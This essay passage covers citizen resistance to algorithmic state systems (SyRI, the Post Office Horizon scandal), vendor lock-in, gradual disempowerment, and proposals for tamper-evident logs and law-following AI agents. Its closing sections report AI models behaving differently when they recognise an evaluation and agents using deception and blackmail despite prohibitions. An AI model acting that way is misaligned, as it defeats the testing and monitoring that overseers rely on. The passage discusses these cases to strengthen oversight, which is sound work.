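The Dutch government's SyRI system flagged people for fraud investigation without notifying them. It was a risk-scoring system, far simpler than frontier AI. From 2014, Dutch law let public bodies use it to combine up to 17 categories of personal data, including tax, benefit and housing records. The government also kept the risk model secret. Someone wrongly flagged would therefore have struggled to find others in the same position.

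Civil society groups and two well-known writers sued in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. They challenged the law itself, so they did not need to find a victim. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had not given the judges enough information to check how SyRI worked. The court treated this lack of transparency as part of the violation, so it could rule against the system without understanding it.

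The ruling came six years after the legislation took effect and nearly two years after the lawsuit began. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI, so the case did not test whether people would have resisted if the government had defied the ruling. The judgment also did not end data pooling. In 2024 the Dutch parliament approved a broader data-sharing law that critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

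### Records in the vendor's hands

Sub-postmasters in Britain, who ran local post offices under contract, could see that something was wrong, but each saw only one branch. From 1999, the state-owned Post Office made them use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon was conventional software, not frontier AI. When it showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of offences such as theft and false accounting. The Post Office brought about 700 of these prosecutions.

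The Post Office told many sub-postmasters who rang for help that nobody else had the problem. Each had only a private signal of the fault, and the Post Office's statement about everyone else was false. English courts also presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it had not. Much of that evidence was in Fujitsu's records, which an individual sub-postmaster had little chance of obtaining.

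In 2009 the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters, and Alan Bates helped found an alliance of victims. Eventually 555 people joined a group lawsuit against the Post Office. The Post Office resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors and at one stage argued that it did not control the log. On 16 December 2019, twenty years after the rollout began, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

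The Post Office had agreed a settlement of £57.75 million a few days earlier. Legal and funding costs took most of it, leaving the claimants about £12 million, or roughly £21,600 each. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, but most of those convicted still had to challenge theirs one by one.

Then in January 2024 the broadcaster ITV showed a drama about the scandal, which millions of people watched. Within ten days the government promised a law to clear the victims as a group, and Parliament passed it that May. The judgment had been public for four years, but the drama gave far more people the same story at the same time. The earlier work of campaigners and a public inquiry also contributed, as did the approaching general election.

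The sub-postmasters controlled nothing the Post Office needed, but they won in a country with independent courts, newspapers and a government that wanted votes. In a captured state using the same software, they might have lost even after learning that they were not alone.

### Court orders that need the vendor

The Dutch government could obey the SyRI judgment by switching a system off. A court order that requires a system to do something new is easier to obstruct. Suppose a court orders a ministry to resume pension payments to 40,000 people whom the company's AI wrongly removed from the rolls. The clerks who once made payments by hand have retired, and the company says a safe correction will take nine months. That may be true, so people who would protest against open defiance cannot tell whether the company is defying the court.

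An organization can remain dependent on a vendor long after a court has found fault with the vendor's system. The Post Office was still paying Fujitsu to run Horizon in 2025, almost six years after the High Court found the system at fault.

A fixed deadline for the payments would expose the delay, as in the earlier pension example, but the ministry would still need a way to comply. A legislature could require the ministry to keep a second system and use it to pay pensions for one week every year. Officials would then know whether the ministry could manage without the company, and the company could not easily claim that only it could carry out the court's order.

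By late 2026, the United States government used frontier AI widely but could still change suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The next month, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to federal agencies at $1 for the first year, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. In December the Pentagon began offering Google's Gemini to about three million military and civilian personnel.

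The government's break with Anthropic in February 2026 gave some indication of how hard it would be to leave a vendor. Some agencies dropped Claude quickly, but President Trump gave users such as the Pentagon up to six months. The government had more leverage than Anthropic, since a replacement supplier was ready and an appeals court was willing to uphold the company's designation.

These agreements gave officials access to AI models, but they are not evidence that AI was making final decisions about taxes or benefits. The low prices give agencies a reason to build their work around the models before they know how much it will cost to stop using them. A company that had captured a state would want systems that no rival could replace for months or years.

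### Coordination without leverage

A public signal can help people unite against the leader of a coup, but *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a loss of power that can happen without anyone intending it. Governments and firms adopt AI because it is cheaper and more effective, and those that hold back fall behind. States have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which has given rulers a reason to listen to them. That reason weakens as AI takes over this work.

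States funded mainly by oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they depend less on taxing their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits could become similarly unresponsive to its citizens. If the state then supported people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on the state more than it depended on them.

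The argument is mainly about leverage. Suppose each of the ten groups from the first example supplies the dominant actor with 10 units of work, taxes and cooperation, and the actor backs down if it loses 70 units. Seven groups can then force it to back down by withholding what they supply. The table shows what happens as AI replaces part of what each group supplies.

| Share AI replaces | What each group can withhold | Groups needed |
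|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 |
| 10% | 9 | 8 |
| 20% | 8 | 9 |
| 30% | 7 | 10 |
| 40% | 6 | More than 10 |

At 40 percent, the ten groups lose even if they all hear the same ruling, trust one another completely and strike on the same day.

Coordination becomes harder even before this point. At 30 percent, the attempt fails if any group stays out. With the payoffs used earlier, a group would then resist only if it thought the chance of all nine others joining was above 11/17, or about 65 percent. If each of the others is 95 percent likely to join, that chance is only 63 percent, so the group does not resist. The same 95 percent likelihood would have been more than enough when only seven groups were needed.

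Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that elections might continue in such a world but no longer decide much. She said, though, that she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI got no better than it was when she spoke.

People still have considerable leverage because they can withhold their labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* reports that labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 percent for more than a century. If that share fell towards zero, leverage would depend increasingly on who controlled electricity, chips, land and weapons. A dominant actor could then need as few people as the ruler in Myerson's island example would need if AI replaced most of his captains.

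*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. This assumption matters because people who could still stop data centres from being built or supplied with chips would have leverage. They would have to use it early, when each step towards automation might still look like an ordinary efficiency measure.

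### Logs and law-following agents

Automation could also make unlawful conduct easier to prove, because a computer can record the instructions given to an AI agent, while a minister's improper spoken order to a clerk may leave no record. A complete log could show who gave an instruction, which version of the model carried it out and whose cases it changed. A sub-postmaster with access to such a log might have seen that someone at Fujitsu had altered her accounts. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers log their own internal use of AI and review the logs for signs of tampering.

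Such a log is useful against the company only if the company cannot rewrite it undetected. An outside body could keep a copy, or publish a short digital fingerprint of each day's log. Changing a single entry would change the fingerprint, so anyone with the log could detect the alteration. Neither method would recover an instruction the company never recorded.

The agents might also refuse unlawful orders themselves. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should rigorously obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Their loyalty to the person or body they serve would hold only within those limits. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that governments should verify that agents obey the law before giving them any public power.

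Lawsuits after the event may not be enough, since governments often have legal immunity and AI misconduct can be hard to detect. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) reports that O'Keefe and colleagues therefore favour certifying AI systems before government bodies deploy them. They also suggest treating some unlawful administrative acts by AI as void. A citizen could then ignore a void demand without first winning in court, although she would still need other officials to treat it as void.

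Such agents would reverse the effect of automation in the example of officials who receive an unlawful order. They would refuse regardless of punishment or what other officials might do. Suppose they did half the work, and the government lost as much by replacing them as it would have by punishing the people they had displaced. It would then lose at least 5 by breaking the law, even if every human official complied, so it would back down if it stood to gain only 4. If the agents also followed court rulings, a single judgment could change how thousands of them act at once, which would give the court real power to enforce its decisions.

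But the agents would need to know whose reading of the law to follow. Davidson and colleagues ask what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal. If the agents deferred to a captured court, they might carry out its rulings more faithfully than reluctant clerks would. A clerk who dislikes an oppressive law can lose a file or overlook a missing form, but a strictly law-following agent would not. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) list "perfect enforcement" among the risks its participants discussed.

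Existing law may also miss the harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when people take them but damaging when AI takes them at great speed or scale. For example, compiling a file on every critic in the country each night is surveillance, even if reading one critic's public posts may be trivial. An agent could look for the purpose behind a privacy law, but Hernandez Delgado argues that this requires moral and social judgement, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues had hoped the law would offer a more objective standard than contested human values.

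Hernandez Delgado mainly objects that nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will keep obeying the law after it passes a test. She cites experiments in which AI models behaved differently when they recognised an evaluation, and others in which agents used deception and blackmail despite explicit prohibitions. She recommends tests designed to expose such changes in behaviour, and monitoring once the agents are in use.

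A company that controls the agents could also change them on purpose. It might submit a law-abiding version for certification, then install one more obedient to the company in the next routine update. Hernandez Delgado suggests that significant retraining could trigger a new review, just as a change to a regulated investment fund can require new approval. The regulator would need its own way to check which version the ministries were running, because the company's assurance would be weak evidence in a dispute about the company.
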